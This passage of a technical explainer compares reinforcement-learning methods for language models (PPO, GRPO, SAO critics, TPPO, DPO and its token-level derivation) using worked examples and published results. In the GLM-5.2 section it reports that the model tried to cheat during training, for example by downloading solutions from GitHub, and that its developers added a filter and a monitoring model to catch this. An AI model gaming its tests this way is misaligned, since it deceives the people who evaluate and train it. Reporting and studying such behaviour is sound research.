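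The critic can have its own λ. Most of the 2026 systems described below set it to 1, which trains the critic directly on final rewards. Its targets then contain none of its own earlier predictions, so values cannot grow without limit as they do in Baird's example.

### PPO's clipped update

Generating a batch of responses is expensive, so developers like to take several update steps on each one. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the responses. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, corrects for this with the ratio ρ_t = π(a_t|s_t)/π_old(a_t|s_t) and limits how much the policy gains from moving further. It maximises

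E[ min( ρ_t A_t, clip(ρ_t, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_t ) ],

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range.

Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token had probability 0.10 when the model wrote it. The objective stops increasing once the probability rises to 0.12 if the token's advantage is positive, or falls to 0.08 if it is negative. The minimum matters when the probability has moved the wrong way. For example, if the advantage is negative but changes elsewhere in the network have raised the probability to 0.15, the objective still pushes it down.

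### Group averages in place of the critic

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, keeps the clipped objective and drops the critic. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and every token of response i gets the advantage

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (standard deviation of the group).

If one of the eight responses is correct, the numerator is 0.875 for that response and −0.125 for each of the others. If all eight get the same reward, every numerator is zero and the model learns nothing from the group's rewards. The last row of the table above shows Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division.

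GRPO became famous in January 2025 through DeepSeek-R1, a model that used it to learn mathematical and other reasoning. According to *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026), open-source developers then largely abandoned critics, citing lower memory use, simpler programs and the unreliability of learned values. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, so removing it frees a lot of memory.

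Giving every token in a response the same credit is correct on average. In the two-token example, the reference model's average reward is 0.6, and the true advantage of A as a first token is −0.4. With 0.6 as the baseline, the first token gets an advantage of 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 in the response AB and −0.6 in AA. Neither value is correct alone, but after A the model writes B 10% of the time and A 90% of the time, so the average is 0.14 − 0.54 = −0.4. An exact critic would give −0.4 every time, so its benefit here is less noise.

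Ordinary chat responses arguably have no long horizon in any useful sense. *Back to Basics* (Arash Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) argued for treating the whole response as one action. An already fine-tuned language model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens, so its samples vary far less than the early movements of a robot that starts out moving at random. The deterministic transitions and the terminal reward also support this view. In the paper's experiments, PPO did best at λ = 1, with no bootstrapping. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also treats the whole completion, rather than each token, as the unit to optimise.

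### Long tasks and GLM-5.2

These arguments are weaker for agents, which call tools, read the results and may work for hours. Attempts at the same task can differ greatly in length, and a group of eight cannot enter training until the slowest attempt finishes. By then the policy may be several versions newer than the one that generated the fast attempts. Some tasks also happen only once, as when a model learns from work with a real user, so there is no group to average.

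*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (SAO; Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) removed the group and restored the critic. SAO trains on each attempt as soon as it finishes. It gives the critic extra training beforehand and updates it twice for every policy update. The critic's gradients had been much larger than the policy's, mainly in the attention layers, so SAO freezes those layers in the critic. It also drops any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it. In the mathematics runs, the ratio of the new probability to the old had to be between 0.7 and 6.

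Tool results needed a change to the one-step error. The model did not write them, so predicting values in the middle of a tool's output adds noise. SAO skips from the last token of one action to the first token of the next:

δ = r + γV(start of next action) − V(last token of this action).

Hou and colleagues describe this as filtering out the environment's randomness. It removes the critic's predictions within the tool's output, but a lucky result still raises the value at the start of the next action, so the problem of lucky tool calls described in the previous section remains.

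A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained with GRPO and with SAO, both using batches of 128 attempts. Each GRPO batch had 16 prompts with eight attempts per prompt, while each SAO batch had 128 prompts with one attempt per prompt.

| Accuracy (%) | Standard GRPO | GRPO with SAO's clipping | SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 84.2 | 93.5 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 54.8 | 70.8 | 74.8 |
| HMMT, November 2025 | 76.0 | 84.0 | 88.3 |
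| IMOAnswerBench | 55.8 | 70.0 | 74.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | – | 27.0 | 29.8 |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, so its scores are from just before the collapse. Most of the improvement over it came from the stricter clipping, which doesn't require a critic. Replacing the group with single attempts and a critic added about four points in mathematics and three in software. The group and critic methods scored about the same at first and separated only after about 400 steps.

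Hou and colleagues, two of whom were interns at the Chinese company Z.ai, report that Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. Earlier GLM models had used GRPO. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* explains that GLM-5.2's training tasks ran so long that the team split single attempts into pieces, which made averaging across attempts difficult. Attempts cut at different points don't share a starting text from which to compare them, but a critic can estimate a value wherever a piece begins. SemiAnalysis lists SAO among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3.

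GLM-5.2's scores don't isolate the effect of the critic. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 closes in on closed-source leaders in coding marathons* reports a rise from 63.5 to 81 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, but Z.ai had also changed the architecture, context length and training tasks. During training, GLM-5.2 tried to cheat more often than its predecessor, for example by downloading solutions from GitHub. A critic doesn't prevent this, because it learns to predict whatever reward the tests give. Z.ai added a filter and a second language model to catch such actions.

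Training on single attempts doesn't strictly require a critic either. *Rethinking Groups in Critic-Free RLVR* argues that the group mainly serves to prevent false penalties on tokens in failed responses. Its method filters out some of those tokens and trains on one response per prompt without a critic. It did about as well as group-based methods on reasoning and better on agent tasks.

### Batch size, horizon and cost

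Hou and colleagues compared the methods at a single batch size. Wei and colleagues, at Scale AI, suspected that the choice of batch size determines much of the result. In November 2026 they published a comparison based on more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. Across all runs, PPO and GRPO optimised the same objective but estimated advantages differently.

Their explanation starts from the direction of the gradient. Each method's estimate has an alignment c, the cosine of the angle between its average direction and the true gradient, and a noise scale ν. For a batch of B responses, the expected cosine with the true gradient is about

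c / √(1 + ν/B).

Larger batches reduce the noise but cannot raise the cosine above c. Suppose a critic gives c = 0.8 and ν = 500, while GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000. At a batch size of B = 128, the critic's cosine is 0.36 and GRPO's is 0.25. At B = 16,384, they are 0.79 and 0.94. The two cosines are equal at a batch size of about 2,170. The noise can also grow with the length of the task, because a single final reward is used to evaluate more actions. Wei and colleagues prove an upper bound on ν that is proportional to the number of steps, if the reward stays between 0 and 1 and the true gradient doesn't shrink.

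They tested this on two simulated control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and making a two-legged "half-cheetah" run, with 5, 25 or 200 steps. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with responses of up to 4,096 tokens, and a 4-billion-parameter agent on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns. Each batch size was four times the previous one. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead or PPO no longer led.

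| Task | PPO, heavy bootstrapping (α = 0.1) | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, light bootstrapping (α = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 | GRPO ahead from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 steps | GRPO ahead from 256 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | GRPO ahead from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 steps | GRPO ahead from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 | Tie from 65,536 |
| Half-cheetah, 5 steps | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 | GRPO ahead from 16 |
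| Half-cheetah, 25 steps | GRPO ahead from 4,096 | Tie from 16,384 | PPO still ahead |
| Half-cheetah, 200 steps | Tie from 256 | PPO still ahead | PPO still ahead |
| Mathematics | GRPO ahead from 1,024 | Tie from 1,024 | Tie from 256 |
| Command-line agent | Not tested | Tie from 2,048 | Tie from 2,048 |

GRPO usually needs a larger batch to catch up with PPO when the task is longer, and it overtakes PPO more easily when PPO bootstraps heavily. *Group Policy Gradient* (2025) had already found in control tasks that using group averages can beat PPO when enough simulations run in parallel. To check the explanation, Wei and colleagues estimated the true gradient in the control tasks from about two million trajectories. In the half-cheetah task, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as the horizon grew from 5 to 200 steps. PPO's average gradient direction there was less accurate than GRPO's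 at every checkpoint after the start, and PPO's noise was lower in 66 of 90 comparisons.

The differences were moderate for language models. In mathematics, the best PPO version led GRPO by 2.7 points with batches of 4, but with batches of 1,024 GRPO scored 48.3% and PPO 48.1%. The agent's average scores on two benchmarks were as follows.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
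| 128 | 29.1 | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| 512 | 32.9 | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| 2,048 | 38.9 | 39.1 | 38.5 |

SAO's batch size of 128 lies in the range where a critic helps, so the two papers agree.

Training a critic takes computation, but so does generating more responses. In the agent task, PPO with 128 attempts per batch matched GRPO with 512, using an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. That excludes about 50 GPU-hours spent training the critic beforehand, which all the PPO runs shared. Adding all 50 to one run would bring its total to about 141, still well under half of GRPO's. At 2,048 attempts, however, GRPO reached the same score with 18% to 29% less computation than PPO.

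The agent results come from one training run per setting, and their error bars cover only repeated tests of the finished model. Every run had a fixed number of updates, so a method that learns slowly but eventually scores higher would look worse than it is. The trend across batch sizes is more convincing than any single gap because it appears in all three kinds of task.

In the control tasks, PPO at λ = 1, where the critic is only a baseline, scored within 0.004 of PPO with light bootstrapping at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of the critic's benefit in these tasks must therefore have come from predicting the final outcome at each step, and hardly any from bootstrapping, which uses the Bellman equation to correct one prediction with another.

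### Errors in ordinary critics

If critics are poor at telling one step from the next, that would explain why bootstrapping brings almost no gain. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by stopping a model at several points in each response and letting it finish many times from each one. The share of correct answers estimates the true value at each point, so the change between points shows whether the reasoning in between helped or hurt. In one response, the model incorrectly wrote that an equation's only solution was x = 0. The chance of success dropped by 0.992, while the critic's estimate rose by 0.036.

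Over many responses, the critic predicted the direction of the change in value correctly 50.34% of the time at the start of training and 45.91% at the end, no better than chance. With λ = 0 and a reward only at the end, the advantage of every token but the last is the critic's estimate of this change, so bootstrapping from this critic would push the probabilities of many tokens in the wrong direction. With λ = 1, the critic's error affects only the baseline, so it just adds noise.

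Larger critics don't seem to solve the problem. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) froze an 8-billion-parameter model and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems. Critics of all sizes ended with similar errors, and at every size the results varied sharply across ten repeated training runs.

Shan and colleagues propose an explanation from complexity theory. An ordinary critic reads the text and outputs a number in a single pass through the network, which allows only a fixed number of sequential steps. Theorists have constructed decision processes whose values are as hard to compute as anything a program can solve in polynomial time, and most believe that no network of practical size can compute such values in a single pass. This is only a worst case, like the satisfiability example in the previous section.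 But if the explanation is right, a critic should improve when it can write out intermediate steps, which can be tested.

### Critics with more computation, information or structure

Shan and colleagues' generative critic, GenAC, reads a partial solution, writes out its reasoning and gives the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10. Its training reward is 1 − (r − v)², where v is the prediction rescaled to between 0 and 1 and r is the actual outcome. The average reward is highest when the critic reports the true probability. The prompt also contains the policy's size and recent success rate, because the chance of success depends on which policy will finish the solution. GPT-5 is much better at mathematics than the policy but predicted the policy's success poorly. Given the same information, its mean squared error was 0.129, against 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

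Generative critics improved steadily with size, unlike ordinary ones. When Shan and colleagues tested critics on picking the best of eight continuations, the generative critic succeeded 33% of the time and the ordinary one 20% (guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time). The policy improved less, averaging 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.2% for GRPO and 50.4% for PPO with an ordinary critic. Most of the gain came from two of the six benchmarks. Each training step took about 2.1 times as much compute as with standard PPO.

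Another way to improve a critic is to give it the solution as input. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *LE CRITIQUE*, call this a privileged value function. The policy never receives the extra information, so it cannot depend on it. For the baseline argument to hold, the information must be independent of the token the policy is about to choose, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition, and so do other responses to the same prompt with their rewards. The response's own final reward violates it. If the critic received that reward as input, it could predict it perfectly, every advantage would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing.

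Venkatraman and colleagues used λ = 1, so their critics don't bootstrap. The privileged critic gave the highest training reward in all four of their experiments, with two or three repetitions each. The largest gain came in Sudoku, where the policy fills in one cell per turn and judging a move without the solution means solving much of the puzzle. In a task about predicting what programs do, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. The privileged critic, which saw the three other responses in the group, did better than both. Venkatraman and colleagues also propose a baseline called TETHER, which is a weighted average of the critic's value and the mean reward of the other responses. The worse the critic has been at predicting outcomes, the less weight its value gets.

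A critic that predicts rewards better doesn't always produce a better policy. Wei and colleagues also gave their critics hidden information, and in mathematics they compared a critic that saw the hidden answers with an ordinary one. At the last token, the critic with the answers explained 97% of the variation in rewards and the ordinary one 53%, yet the trained policies differed by at most 0.9 points on validation problems. The two critics were almost equally accurate near the start of a response, so the hidden answers may have helped mostly at the end, when few decisions were left.

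TPPO, the method of Wang and colleagues, changes the form of the critic's output instead. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the value is a probability of success, and each new token is a piece of evidence about it. Bayes' rule then gives

log-odds of V(s′) − log-odds of V(s) = log [ P(a|s, success) / P(a|s, failure) ],

where the log-odds of V are log[V/(1−V)]. If the value is 0.5 and the next token is three times as common in successful continuations as in failed ones, the odds go from 1 to 3 and the value rises to 0.75. If the token after that is half as common in successes, the odds fall to 1.5 and the value to 0.6. TPPO's critic outputs one such increment per token and adds them up, so it has to represent the changes themselves. Its training still uses only the final outcomes.

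TPPO raised average mathematics scores over standard PPO by 7.0 points for a 4-billion-parameter model and 8.4 points for an 8-billion-parameter model. The critic's accuracy in identifying the direction of change improved much less. In a controlled test with a frozen policy, TPPO's critic got the sign of the change right 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss function. Where the measured changes stood out clearly from the sampling noise, the figures were 53.9% and 51.1%. Either these small improvements add up over thousands of tokens, or much of TPPO's gain comes from something else, such as more stable training.

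## Direct Preference Optimization: reading values off the fine-tuned model

PPO and GRPO score fresh responses during training. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) instead trains the language model on a fixed set of preference pairs, with a loss almost identical to the one for fitting a reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss by treating a whole response as one action, so the derivation contains no Bellman equation. A second derivation, published a year later, works token by token. It leads to the same loss and shows that the fine-tuned model's probabilities contain the changes in soft value along a response.

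### The derivation for whole responses

The tilted distribution gives the best policy for a known reward. The first derivation solves the same formula for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log [ π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + V(x), with V(x) = β log Z(x).

V(x) is the soft value of the prompt. Nobody can compute it exactly for a real model because Z(x) is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and V(x) is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels. The last step puts the model in training, π, in place of the unknown π*. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

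−log σ( β log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

The term β log(π/π_ref) is the response's implicit reward. Training starts with π equal to π_ref, so all implicit rewards are zero. Each update raises the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Misjudged pairs get the same extra weight as when fitting a reward model, and Rafailov and colleagues found that the model can degenerate without this weighting. Training keeps the policy and the reference model in memory but needs no reward model or critic.

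Writing the reward as a log-ratio does not restrict which preferences DPO can fit. Any reward function equals some policy's log-ratio plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term affects neither the comparisons nor the optimal policy.

As with a fitted reward model, scores for different prompts are not comparable. In the two-token example at β = 1, AB has a true reward of 2 and an implicit reward of 1.221. Suppose every response to a second prompt has a true reward of 3. The optimal policy for that prompt is the reference model, so all the implicit rewards are 0 and the prompt's value is 3. AB's implicit reward is therefore 1.221 higher than that of any response to the second prompt, although its true reward is 1 lower. This error of 2.221 is the difference between the two prompts' values, 3 and 0.779.

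### The derivation token by token

In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues start from the soft Bellman equation for text, Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′), and its optimal policy, π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/β). Taking the logarithm of the second formula and substituting the first for Q gives

β log [ π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ] = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s).

The implicit reward of a token is thus its true reward plus the change in soft value that it causes. Over a whole response the values telescope, and the value after the last token is zero, so

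Σ_t β log [ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s₀).

The left-hand side is the implicit reward of the whole response. For two responses to the same prompt, V(s₀) cancels in the difference, and we recover the DPO loss.

In the two-token example at β = 1, the implicit reward of A as a first token is log(0.376/0.5), or −0.285, and that of B after A is log(0.451/0.1), or 1.506.

| Output | First token | Second token | Sum | Sum plus V(start) = 0.779 |
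|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | −0.285 | −0.494 | −0.779 | 0 |
| AB | −0.285 | 1.506 | 1.221 | 2 |
| BA | 0.221 | 0 | 0.221 | 1 |
| BB | 0.221 | 0 | 0.221 | 1 |

The last column contains the true rewards. Every other column can be computed from the two models' probabilities alone, but the last also requires the value of the prompt, which one known reward would be enough to find.

Both responses must also be complete. If a judge compared an unfinished text with a finished one, the unfinished text's soft value would remain in the sum. The same algebra works for other processes with deterministic transitions, including the image generators discussed in a later section.

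### What remains after a random step

The whole-response derivation doesn't apply when a model calls a tool such as a search engine, because the derivation treats all the text as chosen in advance. *DPO Meets PPO* illustrates the problem with a small decision process in which chance leads to one of two states, each requiring a different action. Choosing the action after seeing the state earns a reward of 1, while fixing it in advance earns 0.5 on average.

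*DPO Meets PPO* also writes out the correction that random transitions require in the telescoping sum:

Σ_t β log [ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] = Σ_t r(s_t,a_t) − V(s₀) + Σ_t ( E[V(s_{t+1})] − V(s_{t+1}) ).

The last sum measures bad luck. With tools it generally differs between the two responses, so it does not cancel.

The unreliable server from the section on the soft Bellman equation is an example of this effect. A query has a reward of 2 or 0, and an answer from memory has a reward of 1.2. Suppose that every preference pair compares a query with an answer from memory. Bradley–Terry judges prefer the query 69% of the time after a good reply and 23% of the time after a bad one. The query is generated before the reply arrives, so its implicit reward is the same in both cases, and DPO can only fit the average of 46%. At β = 0.25, the resulting policy queries 35% of the time instead of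 the optimal 31%. A reward model that takes the reply as input avoids this error because it can score the two transcripts differently, and reinforcement learning then averages over the scores.

### Why comparisons cannot reveal token rewards

Comparisons of whole responses depend only on total rewards, as described in the first section, which limits what any method can learn from them about individual tokens. The implicit reward is a number for each token, but it may not measure that token's contribution to the human verdict.

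Take two token rewards r and r′ that give every finished response to a prompt the same total, and let d = r′ − r. For any text s, let Φ(s) be the sum of d over the tokens from the prompt to s. Because the texts form a tree, only one path leads to s, so Φ(s) is well defined. Adding token a to s adds d(s,a) to this sum, and therefore

r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Φ is zero at the prompt, where the sum is empty, and zero at the end of every response, where the two totals agree. A function of the state that enters the reward this way is called a potential. So any two token rewards with equal totals differ only by a potential. Conversely, adding a potential that is zero at the prompt and at the end of every response leaves all totals unchanged, because its terms telescope. Whole-response comparisons therefore cannot distinguish r from r′, however many are collected.

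Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that potential-based shaping, which adds the difference in a potential Φ between successive states to the reward, also leaves the optimal policy unchanged. This remains true under the penalty, because the soft value V(s) and Q(s,a) for every token a all fall by Φ(s). The differences between Q(s,a) and V(s) determine the policy, and they stay the same. DPO can therefore find the right policy even if the token rewards it finds are wrong.

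The table shows the implicit reward next to two token rewards from the first section: the terminal reward and the reward that splits AB's 2 points between its tokens.

| Token | Terminal reward | Reward spread over tokens | Implicit reward, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A first | 0 | 1 | −0.285 |
| A after A | 0 | −1 | −0.494 |
| B after A | 2 | 1 | 1.506 |
| B first | 0 | 0 | 0.221 |
| Either token after B | 1 | 1 | 0 |

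The totals in the last column are all 0.779 lower than those in the other two, so comparisons between totals are the same in every column. All three rewards give the same optimal policy, so DPO produces the same implicit rewards whichever is the true reward. Only the implicit reward has a soft value of zero in every state, because it already includes the change in value.

The one-to-one map between token rewards and next-token scores from the earlier section does not remove this ambiguity, because adding the same constant to all the scores in a state leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. That unknown constant is the potential.

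What researchers call "credit assignment" by DPO therefore includes a change in soft value, which depends on the reference model and on β. For the first A, the implicit reward rises from −0.285 at β = 1 to +0.131 at β = 0.25, although the reward for writing A is the same, because a policy with a weaker penalty can more easily follow A with B. In real text, the blame for a false figure may fall on an earlier word that made the error likely.

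### Experiments with summaries

Rafailov and colleagues tested the token-level view on Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, trained with DPO to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset.

The main illustration from Rafailov and colleagues uses a post by someone who gave an interviewer a salary range of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000. They took a correct summary of the post, changed the offer to $250,000 and the "entry level position" to a "management position", and coloured each token by its implicit reward. The two false passages stood out, while the colours of the other tokens hardly changed. The second error stood out even with the first in the model's context. An appendix adds summaries with a made-up knee injury and a made-up iPhone. The paper acknowledges that this evidence is qualitative, and a handful of examples cannot show how often the method finds an error.

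A second experiment measured whether search improves a DPO model's output. For an unfinished text that starts at s₀ and ends at s, the token-level formula can be rearranged into

V(s₀) + β log π*(text) = rewards so far + β log π_ref(text) + V(s).

Because V(s₀) is fixed, ranking partial texts by their probability under the optimal policy also ranks them by their combined reward so far, future value and log-probability under the reference model. Beam search does roughly this by keeping the k most probable partial texts at each step, so the output it favors may not have the highest reward. In the two-token example at β = 1, the most probable outputs are BA and BB, with a reward of 1 each, because the reference model so rarely generates AB.

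The team tested models trained at three values of β on 256 posts, with GPT-4 comparing each output to the summary that people had preferred. Using five beams instead of one raised the win rate by 10 to 15 points. A win rate near one half has a standard error of about 3 points at this sample size, so the gain is probably not due to chance. With more than five beams, the win rate fell and the summaries became much longer. A 6-billion-parameter model trained with PPO showed a similar pattern, but its win rate fell beyond two beams.

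Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which a wider search finds texts whose learned reward is too high. This is plausible but not the only explanation, because wide beams also make ordinary language models repeat and copy text. One of the paper's 20-beam summaries goes on to reproduce the original post.

### Falling likelihoods

DPO often lowers the probabilities of both the preferred and the rejected response, with the rejected response's probability falling faster. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency for both probabilities to go to zero.

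*From r to Q* offers an explanation based on the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses:

Σ_y π_ref(y|x) β log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] = −β KL(π_ref, π).

This average is zero at the start of training and must fall as soon as the policy changes. In the two-token example at β = 1, it ends at −0.179, even though three of the four outputs become more probable. The drop in the probability of AA, the reference model's most frequent output, outweighs the three increases.

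Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses before DPO, as the 2023 paper recommends when the model that generated the response pairs is unavailable. The preferred responses then resemble samples from the reference model, so their average log-probability has to fall during DPO too. When Rafailov and colleagues included this step, the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected responses both fell while the gap between them grew. When they skipped it, the average implicit reward showed no clear trend, and that of the preferred responses stayed above zero.

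Some decline in likelihood is also reasonable for individual responses. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that, to a first approximation, an update raises a response's likelihood if its true chance of winning a comparison exceeds the chance the model currently implies. It may be right for a mediocre response to become less likely, even if it beat a worse one.

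But these arguments don't explain the largest declines. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) trained three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on a single prompt with one-token answers such as "Yes", "Sure", "No" and "Never". The preferred token's probability fell in every run, by between 0.21 and 0.96. When the two answers had similar meanings, the probability often moved to tokens with the opposite meaning. The loss doesn't prevent this because it depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. If each token had its own adjustable score, a small update would raise the preferred token's probability, so the collapse must come from parameters that the tokens share. *DPO-Shift* (2025) also identifies similarity between the two responses as a cause, and found that average likelihoods fall on test data as well as on the training pairs.

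### When DPO and RLHF give different results

The 2023 paper presented DPO as a simpler way to solve the same problem as RLHF with PPO. Its early results, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, favoured DPO. On TL;DR, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries beat human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO's. People preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's did 26% of the time.

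In theory, the two methods have the same optimum, the tilted distribution, if the data are unlimited and the models can represent both the true reward and the optimal policy. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) analyses what happens when these conditions fail, measuring a policy by its true average reward minus the KL penalty. The results below assume unlimited data and perfect optimisation.

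| | Reward model can fit the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can represent the optimum | Same result | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot represent the optimum | RLHF at least as good | Either can be better |

DPO has the advantage in the top right because it skips training a separate reward model, and a poor reward model loses information before reinforcement learning begins.

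Changing the two-token example shows why RLHF does better in the bottom left. Suppose β is 1, the reward for AB is raised to 12, and the policy can change only its first token, while the second keeps its reference probabilities. Starting with A then earns 0.1 × 12 = 1.2 on average and starting with B earns 1, so RLHF with an exact reward model starts with A 55% of the time. DPO trains on pairs written by the reference model. When one response starts with A and the other with B, the one starting with A is AA 90% of the time, and AA loses 73% of those comparisons. The other 10% of the time it is AB, which almost always wins. The response starting with B therefore wins 66% of these pairs, and DPO starts with A only 34% of the time.

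The average loses the size of AB's advantage, as it did with the unreliable server. A win by 11 points counts barely more than a win by 5. A reward model can recover the margin from enough data because it scores AB and AA separately, but this policy cannot treat them differently. Collecting new pairs from the current policy wouldn't help, since the second token would follow A with the same frequencies as before. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that such online versions of DPO may not close the gap when the policy is too limited. If the reward model and the policy have exactly the same limitations, ordinary DPO and RLHF give equal results, and online DPO can beat both.

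With limited data, the methods can give different results even when the models are flexible enough. A reward model has to learn only the reward, but a DPO policy has to learn action values, which combine the reward with the reference model's behaviour. In the original two-token example, the reward for AB is 2, while the right probability for a first A also depends on how often the reference model writes B after it. Shi and colleagues call this the "curse of value function".

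They prove a version of the claim for two-token responses with d numerical features, only k of which affect the part of the reward that the model has to learn. With n comparisons, the squared error of the fitted reward shrinks like k log d / n for one kind of reward model, but no faster than d/n for DPO. With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as much data for the same error, ignoring constants. However, fitting that reward model requires searching for the best set of k features, which is computationally hard. For a more practical estimator, the guaranteed error shrinks only like √(k log d / n). The lower bound for DPO applies once n is at least on the order of d², where the practical estimator's guarantee is no better than DPO's rate, so only the first estimator has a proven advantage.

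Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another network as the true reward. RLHF beat DPO when they froze half of the policy's layers, but DPO did better when RLHF's reward model had most of its layers frozen. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, an ordinary reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implicit reward when data were scarce. These results fit the theory, but the models are small, and the experimenters chose restrictions that match its assumptions.

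Shi and colleagues also suggest that DPO beat PPO in the 2023 experiment on positive film reviews because PPO had a weak reward model. This can't be the whole explanation, because DPO achieved more reward at every level of KL divergence even than a version of PPO that used the true reward. PPO must have fallen short of its own optimum, which the theory rules out by assuming perfect optimisation. However, Shi and colleagues list several larger studies in which RLHF with a good reward model did better than DPO. We therefore can't tell much from the shared optimum about which method will work better in a given training run.

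### Training with token-level quantities

The token-level derivation led several teams to try to improve training by working with individual tokens. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), or TDPO, changes the penalty. At every token of a response, it computes KL(π_ref, π) over the whole vocabulary, and it adds the difference between the two responses' totals to the DPO loss. Under ordinary DPO, the divergence grew much faster along rejected responses than along preferred ones. One version of TDPO kept the two more balanced, but this didn't clearly improve the answers. *TGDPO* (2025) found that TDPO scored very close to DPO on three standard tests of chat quality.

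*DPO Meets PPO* proposes Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which trains one model with DPO and then uses its implicit rewards to train a second model with PPO. The second model receives the implicit reward at every token and a small reward model's score at the end. The experiments used Llama-3-8B and two benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed opponent. The win rates below are adjusted for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

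| Method | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| TDPO | 20.1 | 13.2 |
| PPO | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| RTO with all rewards moved to the last token | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RTO with the DPO total subtracted at the last token | 27.5 | 19.2 |

In the last row, the implicit rewards add up to zero over each response, so the total reward is the small reward model's score. By the proof above, they are then a potential and do not change the optimal policy. Yet this version did about as well as full RTO. Most of the gain must therefore come from receiving rewards earlier in the response rather than from the DPO model's score for the whole response.

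The PPO settings may explain why earlier rewards helped. The experiments used λ = 0.95, at which the final reward of a long response hardly reaches the first tokens except through the critic. At λ = 1, a potential would change each token's return only by an amount that depends on the text before it, as a baseline does. Earlier rewards might therefore help less at λ = 1, which the experiments did not test.

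*DPO Meets PPO* also argues from theory that token rewards make search much easier. With a vocabulary of A tokens and responses of H tokens, finding the best response from whole-response scores can require trying all A^H responses. If some response has a probability of at least A^(−ξ) under an ideal policy, token rewards can cut this to A^(ξ+1). But the proof uses the ideal policy's log-probabilities as token rewards, and these already show whether a partial text is promising. A terminal reward, which is zero for every token but the last, is also a token reward but would not help in this way.

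The most recent of these methods, *Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026), multiplies each token's implicit reward by a credit before adding up the rewards. A small network sets the credit from the size of the implicit reward and the reference model's uncertainty at that token, and the credits average 1 within each response. The credits change throughout training because the implicit rewards do. In one run, only about a third of the tokens with the highest credit early on were still in the top fifth at the end. Heat maps like the one of the altered salary may therefore look different at different points in training.

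The sum no longer telescopes when tokens get unequal credits. With credits of 0.5 for the first token and 1.5 for the second, the optimal policy's weighted total in the two-token example is 2.117 for AB and 0.111 for BA. The gap is 2.006 instead of the true 1, which raises the predicted preference for AB from 73% to 88%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the normalising terms no longer cancel and call their loss an approximation. Their derivation also optimises each token for its immediate reward and leaves out the value of the text that follows.

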